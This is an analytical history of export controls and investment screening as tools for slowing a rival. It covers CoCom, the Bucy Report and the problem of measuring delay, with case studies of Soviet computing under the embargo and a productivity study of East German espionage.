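# Export controls and investment screening as tools for slowing a rival's technological progress: the historical record

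## What the tools are and how to tell whether they slowed a rival

Export controls forbid sellers from transferring goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. Investment screening can be inbound, where a government reviews foreign purchases of its own companies and can block them, or outbound, where it limits what its own investors may fund or build abroad. States use these tools for many purposes, including keeping weapons away from terrorists and showing disapproval of another government's conduct. One of the oldest purposes, and probably the hardest to assess, is to slow a rival power's technological progress.

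Arguments over export controls are mostly about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, because hardly anyone proposes selling weapons to an enemy. The same milling machine can shape a propeller for a tanker or a submarine, and a computer that handles a payroll can also help design a warhead.

### How a licence works

A US company that wants to export a controlled dual-use item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department. BIS passes the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, each of which recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency dispute process. An approval may carry conditions, and officials can check on the buyer before granting the licence or after the goods have shipped. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government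 Accountability Office, reports that BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023, about 50% more than in 2013, and made 1,509 checks on buyers. The bureau's licensing arm had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology, and the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Buyers respond with diversion, which means moving a controlled good to a forbidden user through false papers, front companies or third countries. Forbidden users can also rent some goods over a network instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) responds to this gap by requiring licences for chips bound for overseas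 data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries of concern.

These controls fall well short of an embargo. In 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, only $500 million of the $106.6 billion in US exports to China needed a BIS licence, and the government approved most of the controlled technology. An approval also doesn't show that the goods arrived, so counting licences gives the wrong figure for what a target obtained. In November 2026, a US House committee released records of licences for more than 879,000 AI chips bound for China, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

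### Getting other suppliers to refuse

A refusal to sell matters only if the buyer can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Specialists use the term "foreign availability" for cases where a supplier outside the control sells one. The opposite case is a chokepoint, a product that the target needs and that only a few suppliers, all within the control, can make. Congress accepted in the policy statement of the current law, the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), that controls by one country alone on widely available items are generally less effective. Much of the history of export controls is therefore about getting allies to join them.

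American export controls began in wartime. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* traces them from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to the Export Control Act of 1949, in which Congress accepted, supposedly as a temporary measure, that controls would continue in peacetime. The 1949 Act was meant to relieve shortages at home, support foreign policy and protect national security. It left the executive almost free to decide what to control and largely shut out the courts. In 1952 NATO chose to put the quality of its forces ahead of their size. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this choice locked the alliance into denying technology to the other side, since an army that relies on better weapons has to stop the enemy from getting them too.

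The allies ran their joint export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which started work in January 1950. It had no treaty, no enforcement power and quite possibly no founding document, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Members kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for dual-use industrial goods. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception, which required the agreement of all the others. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half of the requests came from the United States, which had a reputation as the strictest member. Washington's early leverage was the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end aid to countries that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc,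 but no president ever carried out the threat.

The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. It has 42 members, including Russia, and no named target. Members share a control list and information about their exports, but each government decides for itself which sales to allow, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

### Products, machines and know-how

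Even a united group of suppliers has to decide what to refuse to export. Until the 1970s, US officials concentrated on finished products. *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that this was the wrong focus. It soon became known as the Bucy Report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments.

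The argument is that a buyer who gets a finished product usually gets little more than the use of it, because taking it apart rarely reveals how the maker produces it today. A buyer who gets production equipment can make more and better things, particularly if it is what the task force called "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line. A buyer who learns how to design and manufacture the product gains the most, because they can go on to improve it. A government that later stops shipping machines can't take back what its engineers have already taught.

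Subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices then rated 17 routes by which technology travels. They put turnkey factories (plants that the seller builds and hands over ready to run) and joint ventures at the top, and bare product sales, brochures and trade exhibits at the bottom. Patent and technology licences, which are private contracts unrelated to export licences, appeared three times in the ranking. All four groups rated a licence with extensive teaching as highly effective and one without know-how as hardly effective, with a middling version in between. The amount of teaching matters much more than what the parties call the deal. The task force therefore wanted officials to approve most product sales with little review and concentrate on transfers that involve active instruction. Congress wrote the recommendations into the Export Administration Act of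 1979.

The ratings are expert opinion, and the task force itself called the ranking "obviously arbitrary." Most subcommittee members came from companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel, which stood to gain from freer product sales. But the four groups worked separately and reached very similar results. Products and know-how are also harder to separate than the ranking suggests. The task force admitted that the mere presence of a large imported computer trains programmers and managers, whatever the buyer promised to use it for.

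Technology transfer also depends on the recipient country's absorptive capacity, the usual term for the ability of its firms and institutes to understand, use, copy and improve on the technology they obtain. The task force said this requires a clear, funded goal, competent people, and suppliers of parts and instruments, and it believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these.

Customs inspection misses much of the know-how that a rival can acquire. A rival can buy a whole company, including its engineers, files and working methods, or invite a foreign investor to build a plant on its soil and train the staff. Export law covers some of these transfers. Under the U.S. Code, telling a foreigner about controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export, and the rules apply to joint ventures as well as sales. But they apply only to listed items, and a good engineering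 team knows many things that are not on any list. Inbound screening lets a government review the purchase as a whole. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions.

Congress reformed both systems in the same defence bill in August 2018. The Export Control Reform Act gave the president permanent authority over dual-use exports, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let CFIUS review some investments that do not give the foreign investor control. Limits on outbound investment came later. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, a chipmaker that accepts US subsidies may not substantially expand its production in China.

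### Schelling's test

Controls reduce sales for companies in the country that imposes them, leaving those companies with less money for research. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the US diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 standard that a control should reduce the other country's military strength by enough to justify the harm it does at home, including any loss of military strength there.

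Frederic Scherer said he could not see the logic of weighing one's own costs against an enemy's in this way, and Schelling's *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967) started from that remark. The best answer may be in a secret CIA paper, *An Analytical Framework for a Study of Economic Warfare* (1951). It granted that trade makes both sides richer. But military strength is relative, so a trade that enriches both can still leave one of them weaker against the other. A ban can therefore be worth having even if it makes both poorer.

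The test is hard to apply with numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported in 1987 on Pentagon studies which estimated that free access to the denied technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. Both ends of the US range are 14.6 times the corresponding Soviet saving, which suggests that someone estimated the saving and multiplied it by a constant. If so, the whole result depends on that constant. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate, also from 1987, that controls cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year. If the Pentagon's spending figure is also annual, the cost falls within the range of the benefit and the test is inconclusive. The cost estimate is uncertain too,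 because the National Academies pointed out that the categories on the control list don't match those in US trade statistics, so nobody could directly calculate the controls' effect on exports.

### Why a lag is not a delay

The rival's loss is the harder half of the sum. People often reach for the lag, the number of years by which a country's best technology trails the leader's, because it is the number they can see. What a control contributes is delay, the extra time the target needed because of the control:

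delay = date the rival reached the capability − date it would have reached it without the control

Suppose the leading country starts making chips with a feature size of three micrometres in 1976 and refuses to sell its rival the equipment. (Feature size is the size of the smallest parts on a chip, and engineers use it to mark generations of chipmaking.) The rival makes its first such chips in 1986. An official defending the embargo will be tempted to credit it with the whole ten-year lag.

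In the same history with the sale allowed, the rival's planners take three years to agree on a budget. The equipment arrives at a factory with impure chemicals and unreliable power, and the engineers who understand it work for a different ministry. Production starts in 1984 instead of 1986, so blocking the sale caused two years of the ten-year lag. The other eight years would have occurred anyway.

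An outside observer would record the same facts in this story (1976, 1986, the ten-year lag) regardless of the unseen date, the year the rival would have made its own chips without the embargo. If that year was 1977 instead of 1984, the embargo delayed the rival by nine years. If it was 1988, the embargo sped the rival up by two years. With imported chips freely on sale, the rival would have felt no hurry to build its own factory, and the embargo pushed it into substitution, the replacement of a denied good with a domestic or uncontrolled one. The answer also depends on which capability is measured, because an embargo can easily delay a country's first use of a good computer while leading it to make one sooner.

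A lag that persists for decades is weak evidence that controls slowed a rival. A steady ten-year lag means that the rival is moving as fast as the leader, ten years behind. The Bucy task force expected lags to shrink by themselves, because a follower learns from its own work and from whatever leaks out of the leader's. On that view, controls might explain a lag that doesn't shrink, but so might a badly run industry. In 1986 the CIA found that Soviet semiconductors lagged by eight to nine years and, as Merton reports, called export controls only "possibly" a factor.

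The mistake also happens in reverse. Strange (1958), in *The Strategic Trade Embargoes*, took the launch of Sputnik as evidence that the embargo had not held back Soviet technology. But the launch doesn't show whether the Soviet Union would have succeeded sooner without the embargo, and it may not rule out damage to other industries. CIA analysts had noted in 1951 that a country short of skilled people can replace denied imports quickly if it concentrates its scientists on the problem, but that the industries those scientists leave will then advance more slowly.

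### Estimating the date nobody saw

According to the same CIA paper, the damage from ending trade is impossible to measure without knowing what the trade would have been. Researchers have to use a proxy for what would have happened, and each of the usual proxies is biased.

Leaks offer one comparison. If some factories got hold of a forbidden machine and others did not, the gap between them is some evidence of what open sales would have done. But a target smuggles what it most needs and can best use, so leaked machines tend to make the average denied item look more valuable than it was. Smuggled machines also come without the maker's training and repairs, which biases the estimate the other way. And researchers know only about the leaks that somebody caught. To get around this, the CIA's analysts suggested estimating how much money the Soviet bloc had available for illegal purchases, from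 its trade balance, gold and capital flows, and dividing the total among the goods that agents had seen moving. The method is ingenious, but an error in any of those figures would distort the result.

Another approach is to watch what happens when a government lifts a control. If the target's progress speeds up, the control was probably holding it back. But governments tend to lift controls on things the target can already make or buy elsewhere, so little changes and the control looks useless in hindsight. They also lift controls when relations improve, and then loans, students and foreign investors arrive at the same time as the machines. In that case, the faster progress will overstate the control's effect.

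For recent cases, researchers can compare companies on the Entity List with similar companies that are not on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 465 names in 2023 alone, so there is plenty of data. But officials tend to pick companies that are advanced or close to the military. These companies may have been growing faster than the others before they were listed and may get government money afterwards, and both of these hide the damage. The comparison is also distorted because unlisted companies stockpile in case they are next and pick up customers that the listed ones lose. An unlisted subsidiary may also be able to buy what its listed parent can't. BIS wrote a rule against this in September 2025 but then suspended it, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

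Comparing a rival's plans with its results is, in principle, the most direct way to estimate the delay. If a ministry scheduled a computer for 1975 and delivered it in 1979, the embargo may have delayed it by four years. That estimate is likely to be too high, because planners are optimistic, large projects run late even in countries that aren't under embargo, and managers who miss a deadline have good reason to blame foreigners. But if the planners drew up the schedule after the control began, they may have already allowed for it, which would make the estimate too low. A fairer estimate would subtract the delay on projects in the same country that needed nothing from abroad.

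### What the control was for

A government can use a control to stop a rival, delay it, raise its costs or preserve a lead, and evidence that helps judge whether the control met one of these aims may be useless for judging another.

Stopping means that the rival never gets the capability, or not within any period that matters. This is the most ambitious aim and the easiest to check, because one working example in the rival's hands shows failure. Delaying means that the rival still gets the capability, but later. The formula applies here, and the value of a two-year delay depends on how the leader uses the time.

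A control may raise a rival's costs without delaying its progress. The CIA's 1951 paper calculates the cost to the target by adding up the new plants it has to build, the labour and materials to run them, and the value of the imports it now goes without, then subtracting the resources it used to spend on making exports to pay for those imports. A target with a stockpile bears almost no cost until the stock runs out. The cost then peaks while the target builds plants and retrains workers, and the analysts guessed that it might take about five years to settle down.

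US officials have mostly said they want to preserve a lead. The 2018 law refers to preserving American "qualitative military superiority", and *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (John Krige and Mario Daniels, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) dates the goal of staying at least one technological generation ahead to the 1970s. The lag is the right measure for this aim, but it depends on the leader's speed as much as the follower's. The Bucy task force considered domestic research just as important as controls. It also thought controls protect a sudden breakthrough, which few people understand at first, much better than they protect a lead built up in small steps.

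Whether CoCom succeeded depends on the aim it is judged against. *Hard Then, Harder Now* counts it as a clear failure if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. Another possible aim was to keep the West ahead in advanced military technology. The West did stay ahead, but how much of that lead was due to CoCom is disputed.

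## Soviet computers and microelectronics under CoCom, 1949–1991

The Soviet Union started only slightly behind in computing. Its engineers finished the MESM in 1951. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), it was the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, two years after the British EDSAC. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. By the mid-1960s, though, the American lead was overwhelming, and it was still large when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

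CoCom's embargo was in force for nearly all of this period, so it is an obvious possible cause of the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics. Central planning is another. Most of the debate about this case is over how much each contributed.

### What the embargo withheld

CoCom's embargo list had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958. It stayed close to 150 through most of the 1970s. These counts appear in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. They are a poor measure of the embargo's effect, because one item can cover a whole class of machines. Computers and related equipment were among the most frequent entries. After the Bucy Report of 1976, the United States also wanted its allies to control design and manufacturing know-how, but the allies objected that their laws covered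 only equipment.

The regular way to sell embargoed goods was to request an exception. CoCom's delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests, and each approval covered a single sale. American officials looked at the machine's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, but the American review went through several departments and ran late more often than any other member's.

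Détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s, made these exceptions routine. Approvals averaged about 500 a year from 1971 to 1973 and reached 1,646 in 1975, before falling to 884 in 1976. CoCom refused 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. The value of approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, when computers made up 63% of the value of all approved sales. American companies dominated the computer market, which probably explains why the United States, CoCom's strictest member, also asked for the most exceptions.

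The small number of refusals understates the embargo's effect, because companies rarely apply when they expect to be refused, and the biggest machines stayed out of reach. In the 1970s, Time reported that the US government had stopped the manufacturer Control Data from selling the Soviet Union a $13 million computer called the Cyber 76. The Soviet side had been trying to buy it for three years, and its announced use was a United Nations weather-forecasting programme. All the computer sales that CoCom approved in 1977, for every communist country combined, were worth about as much as 13 Cyber 76s.

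### Copying the IBM 360

American computing developed around business customers, who wanted machines for payrolls and stock records. Manufacturers competed to sell them printers, storage, software and repairs along with the processor. Soviet officials mostly thought of computers as calculating tools for scientists and engineers. Goodman estimates that Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 machines in about 15 years. IBM made over 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

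Goodman believes the Soviet military could have had better transistorised computers before 1964 if it had pushed for them. The Soviet Union also learned less from the West than the embargo allowed, partly because it would not let its specialists travel abroad. This is good evidence that much of the lag had causes unrelated to CoCom.

In 1964 IBM announced its System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A customer who outgrew a small model could move to a larger one without rewriting those programs. IBM built more than 35,000 of the computers by 1970. The Soviet Union started producing its own family of compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, at about the same time. Its three models were hard to program and badly suited to office work, and Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 of them.

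Soviet officials decided to copy the 360, but it is hard to say when. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a top official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the decision about 1964. The Moscow institute that led the project wrote favourably about the 360 in 1966, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, treats a 1967 government resolution on importing foreign computers as the turning point. The official date is December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five Eastern European countries signed an agreement to build the machines together. The CIA also thought the final choice of the IBM design came that year.

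Software was a large part of the attraction, because new machines that obeyed the same instructions as the 360 could run programs that had taken IBM and its customers several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years to write. The embargo could do little about this because IBM had thousands of customers around the world, much of the documentation was public, and several Eastern European countries had legally bought smaller 360s. Time also reported that KGB agents had "evidently spirited away" a 360 from West Germany in the late 1960s.

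The Soviet bloc called its copies of the IBM 360 Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". Engineers built their own hardware to behave like a 360 rather than duplicating IBM's circuits part by part, and Goodman says this took them as long as it had taken IBM to create the original. Six of the seven planned models went on show in Moscow in May 1973, but only three were said to be in production. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a memo from the 1970s, put the project at least three years behind schedule. The embargo might have caused some of that delay, but Ryad also had to coordinate dozens of factories and institutes in countries that had never worked together on anything like it.

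Copying puts a floor under the lag:

lag = time before copying starts + time copying takes

A country that waits two years before copying a rival's computer and then takes six years to copy it will be eight years behind, and doing the same with the next generation will leave it just as far behind. The Soviet bloc was producing several Ryad models in 1973, about eight years after IBM was producing the 360 in 1965. IBM introduced its next family, the 370, in 1970, and Goodman expected the Soviet bloc's version to go into production between 1979 and 1982, nine to twelve years later.

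Even a steady lag is a serious disadvantage in a field that moves this fast. If the leader's computers double in power every two years, a country eight years behind always has machines one-sixteenth as powerful, and the absolute difference keeps growing.

Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." Cappiello agrees and argues that the policy crippled a branch of research that employed some of the country's best minds. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 panel report, also suggests that dependence on outdated Western equipment may have widened the lag, particularly in computing.

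Critics of the Soviet decision to copy IBM's System/360 in the Ryad series may be right, but continuing with Soviet designs was not obviously better. The BESM-6, by far the fastest computer in Soviet serial production until 1973, was about as fast as the American CDC 3600 and much less powerful than the earlier CDC 6600. Ryad gave ordinary Soviet users disk storage and decent Cyrillic printers for the first time. No one knows what Soviet designers would have done with the same money.

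Cappiello also reports that Washington relaxed its policy to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe, and that within months the Soviet government moved resources from its own computer research to acquiring foreign hardware and licences. If the first decision caused the second, loosening the embargo may have set Soviet computing back. But the leak that Holland reports came about three years earlier, so while the new rules may have made imports more attractive, they probably did not prompt the idea of copying IBM.

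### Directorate T and the front companies

The Soviet Union often stole technology it could not buy. In 1963, the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were working on this, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo.

Much of what outsiders know about how the Soviet Union collected Western technology comes from a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, who passed detailed information about it to the West in 1981. Designers of military equipment asked for particular documents or machines. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, handled these requests and could draw on a national fund of about half a billion roubles to meet them. The VPK valued documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, for example, at more than 50,000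 roubles. The KGB, military intelligence and the Eastern European services did most of the collecting, and every year the VPK reported how many requests it had met and how much research money this had saved.

By its own count, the VPK fully met more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980, about half of the total. Soviet officials estimated that about 70% of the items they obtained from the West were under export control. The National Academies panel noted that this share hardly changed in 1981–1985, when Western controls were stricter. The stricter controls might have had no effect, or they might have stopped some shipments while extending control to new goods, which would push the share in opposite directions.

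The Soviet Union usually obtained controlled machines through middlemen. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States at one point, many of them fronts that existed only to place orders. In 1983 his companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven VAX computers from the United States to send to the Soviet Union, where engineers could use them to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

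In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry write that this affair and the Bruchhausen case of 1977–1980, in which smugglers supplied the Soviet Union with semiconductor technology, directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design. They offer no evidence of how much. The National Academies panel thought losing a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much militarily. It made an exception for equipment used to make other products, and Mueller had been delivering chipmaking equipment as well as computers.

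Some Western companies willingly helped the Soviet chip industry. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, firms based in the United States and West Germany helped to build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory. The US Office of Technology Assessment thought that a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland had probably helped Soviet chipmakers too. In the most notorious illegal sale, Toshiba and Kongsberg supplied machine tools.

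### How far behind?

American officials produced several estimates of the Soviet lag, and most of these officials had a reason to prefer a particular answer. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector had contributed to a US lead of about two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports this figure as the size of the whole lead, and "contributed" could mean that controls caused almost all of it or very little. Mountain also had an obvious interest in showing that the controls were worth having.

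The Defense Department later used the Farewell papers to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department had reason to exaggerate, because enormous losses would strengthen its case for strict controls. The Soviet officials behind the original papers also had reason to exaggerate, because they were reporting to their superiors. Hellman (1990) interviewed 12 specialists for *The State of Perestroika and Its Relationship to Western Technology Export Controls*. One of them, Ed Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thought the papers read like the work of a typical bureaucracy, playing up its successes and hiding its weaknesses.

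A second panel, in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, went over the intelligence again at the end of 1990. The main estimates are:

| Estimate | Field | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
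| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductors | 8–9 years |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years |
| National Academies, end of 1990 | Most key technologies | At least 5–10 years |

The Defense Department's figures are hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Its starting lag of 10–12 years is at least double its own export control chief's 1978 estimate. It put the lag at 4–6 years by the mid-1980s, but the CIA found a lag of eight or nine years in 1986, and the 1987 panel, which had access to intelligence, saw no sign of the gap closing. Some of the discrepancy may come from measuring different things, since years can pass between a laboratory sample, mass production and use in a missile. Still, the claim that theft halved the lead looks like the weakest of these estimates.

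The Soviet lag was smaller in weapons. The 1987 panel found that deployed Soviet military equipment was often as modern as its Western counterpart, partly because the Soviet military had priority for people and materials. Western weapons also tended to use older technology than commercial products did, so the Soviet Union could be ten years behind in chips without being as far behind in missiles.

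Another famous figure comes from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western items the Soviet Union had. The VPK's papers show a similar share for the services, 60 to 70% of the requests it met, but the two figures may not be independent, because the Farewell papers were already in Western hands. The CIA also had an interest in drawing attention to foreign spies. McMahon's figure included items the services had acquired openly. Because it was a share of the Western technology in Soviet hands, it does not show how much Soviet military technology depended on the West.

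People cited this kind of figure as proof that the embargo leaked, but it could equally be a sign that the embargo worked, since the Soviet Union would not have needed spies to get technology it could buy openly. The figure does suggest that tighter licensing would have had a limited effect because, as the 1987 panel pointed out, export controls are not an effective way to stop espionage.

### The embargo or the economy

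The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay progress. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a Hoover History Lab study, attributes the lag mostly to the Soviet system. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reaches a similar conclusion. Both recent works draw lessons for controls on China and express doubts about those controls, which is some reason to stress how little CoCom achieved.

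The two positions are closer than they seem. Hanson did not claim that the embargo was the main cause of the lag, and Levin and colleagues accept that a short, specialised control list can delay access to particular technologies. They disagree mostly about how much more an embargo could hold back an economy that already made such poor use of what it had.

The argument that the Soviets absorbed technology poorly starts with how planners rewarded managers. Installing unfamiliar equipment could stop production and cause a factory director to miss the quota. Exceeding the quota by too much was also risky, because this year's output might become next year's target. A computer factory might be judged mainly by how many processors it built. Goodman found that Ryad was weakest in everything else, such as storage and printers, which is what those incentives would produce. Soviet buyers also hindered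 each other. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

Levin and colleagues point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, and that the gap did not close in between. This is weaker evidence about which explanation is right than it seems, because the United States let through a modest number of computers and held back the best ones. The Soviet bloc was also copying a machine from 1964, and such a project takes most of a decade. No one knows how far behind the bloc would have been under the old rules.

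A better test is whether the Soviet Union was just as slow with technology that was not under embargo. If it was, the embargo cannot be the main problem. Hanson's own work on the chemical industry, where the Soviet Union imported Western equipment on a large scale, supports the economic explanation. The imports led to continued dependence, and some plant managers were so nervous about using the equipment that they made British exporters rewrite the instructions to specify how many times to turn a valve and with which hands. In computing, the embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from making good cardboard, but Goodman writes that before Ryad its punched cards were so poor that card readers crushed them and jammed.

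But the embargo was partly responsible for the Soviet Union's trouble absorbing foreign technology. The specialists in Hellman's survey explained that CoCom pushed the Soviet Union towards what they called passive channels, such as scientific papers, catalogues and spying. These supplied machines and documents without the people who knew how to install, run and repair the equipment. The embargo also kept quantities small, so engineers often had to work backwards from a single example. Soviet chemical plants could struggle even with the manufacturer's help, but that doesn't show that the help made no difference.

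The same survey contains the sharpest disagreement on the question. Stephen Meyer, a specialist on the Soviet military at MIT, said that CoCom was not what had held back Soviet industrial and military technology. All the economists agreed that the worst trouble was moving from research to production. Goodman also blamed the economy for most of the lag but thought that the embargo had slowed the Soviet Union down, especially at the top end. Small research and design groups in the defence sector had learned to use the most sophisticated Western computers they could get. They could have used better ones, but Western governments and manufacturers kept the best from them.

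Goodman's account fits the evidence best. The planned economy explains most of the lag, especially in mass production and everyday use. The embargo probably delayed a small number of skilled users somewhat. They needed a few very advanced machines, and many of them worked on weapons. Hanson's "probably" would then be about right for military technology, even though CoCom had little effect on computing in the average Soviet office. None of the estimates is good enough to measure this delay in years.

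The end of the Cold War offers little evidence of how much the embargo slowed Soviet computing. CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers in 1990, but by then anyone could buy them from Taiwan or South Korea, and the Soviet economy was falling apart. Comparing the Soviet Union with its allies is a little more useful. Goodman suspected that some Eastern European countries were ahead of the Soviets in computing for their size, and thought that closer contact with Western specialists was one of the main reasons. These countries also had planned economies and faced the same embargo, so contact seems to have mattered within a planned economy. But this doesn't clearly support blaming either the embargo or the Soviet system, because both CoCom and Moscow restricted contact with the West.

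Historians could probably learn more from the VPK's files than from any of this evidence. The commission fully met about half of the requests it received, so a historian with the project records could check whether weapons and chips were finished sooner when their designers got what they asked for. The comparison would be imperfect because the failed requests were probably for the most closely guarded technology. Economists have made a similar comparison for East Germany, using the flow of stolen information and the productivity of the industries that received it.

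## East Germany's chips and the value of stolen technology, 1970–1989

East Germany faced the same CoCom embargo as the Soviet Union, but it could spy on the West more easily. Its agents shared a language with West German engineers, and until 1961 they could cross the open border along with the many people moving west. The Stasi, which was both secret police and foreign intelligence service, used a database called SIRA to log what its informants in the West delivered. The database, which survived the upheaval of 1989 by luck, lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information.

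The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used SIRA to estimate what this information was worth to East German industry. Although they set out to measure spying, their study is also the best quantitative evidence on the Cold War embargo. If stolen technology made factories more productive, those factories had lacked Western knowledge they could use, and the lack of open access had been holding down their productivity. It is harder to tell how much of that loss the embargo caused.

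### How the study works

The Stasi's evaluators tagged each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the working-paper version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. An item tagged with both "crystal growing" and "optoelectronics" counted once for chemicals and once for electronics. They placed 151,627 items in at least one industry. Of these, 100,279 were in electronics, which includes computers and office machines. That was three times as many as in chemicals, the next largest industry.

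The economists then needed a measure of how well each industry used its resources. They chose total factor productivity, which is the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. Workers with more machines produce more anyway, so the calculation subtracts the contribution of the machines:

productivity growth = growth in output per worker − α × growth in capital per worker

Here α is capital's share of income, which the working paper sets at about one third. If output per worker grows by 9% and capital per worker by 12%, the extra capital accounts for 4 percentage points of the growth and productivity for the other 5. The East German figures come from Gerhard Heske, who rebuilt them from confidential internal documents and converted them into euros. He could do the conversion because many East German goods had a price in both East and West German marks around the monetary union of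 1990.

The main comparison is between what the Stasi stole for an industry and what happened to that industry next:

change in the West–East gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received over the past three years ÷ output) + other factors

A negative ρ means that industries caught up faster, or fell behind more slowly, after the Stasi stole more for them. The other factors in the equation include the initial gap, because followers tend to catch up anyway, and the difference in patent applications, a stand-in for each country's own research effort. The equation also allows for lasting differences between industries and for shocks that hit all industries at once. ρ therefore measures whether an industry did unusually well after the Stasi stole an unusually large amount for it.

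Spies don't end up in industries at random. A simple comparison would understate the benefit of theft if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind, and overstate it if the Stasi backed likely winners. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the supply of information that were unrelated to the Stasi's plans. Informants who had been sending more than 20 items a year sometimes stopped, perhaps because they retired, lost their jobs or feared arrest. Their industry then received less information for reasons probably unrelated to its prospects. When the economists used only the variation from these exits, they estimated a benefit more than twice as large as in the simple comparison. A second version, which relied on informants already active in 1970, gave an estimate about a third larger than the simple comparison. Neither difference was statistically significant,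 so they kept the simple comparison as the more cautious choice.

A burst of West German innovation could also confound the result, because it would widen the gap and give informants more to steal. If the thefts merely tracked West German progress, they should also predict changes in the gap between West Germany and countries that received nothing from the Stasi. Glitz and Meyersson ran this placebo test on 18 other developed countries and found no clear effect when they pooled them. The results for individual countries are less reassuring, because the estimates for the United States, Japan and Portugal were at least as large as the one for East Germany, although they were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

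### What the thefts were worth

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a summary by the paper's publisher, the American Economic Association, reports the same result as a gain of about 15% in East German productivity, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year.

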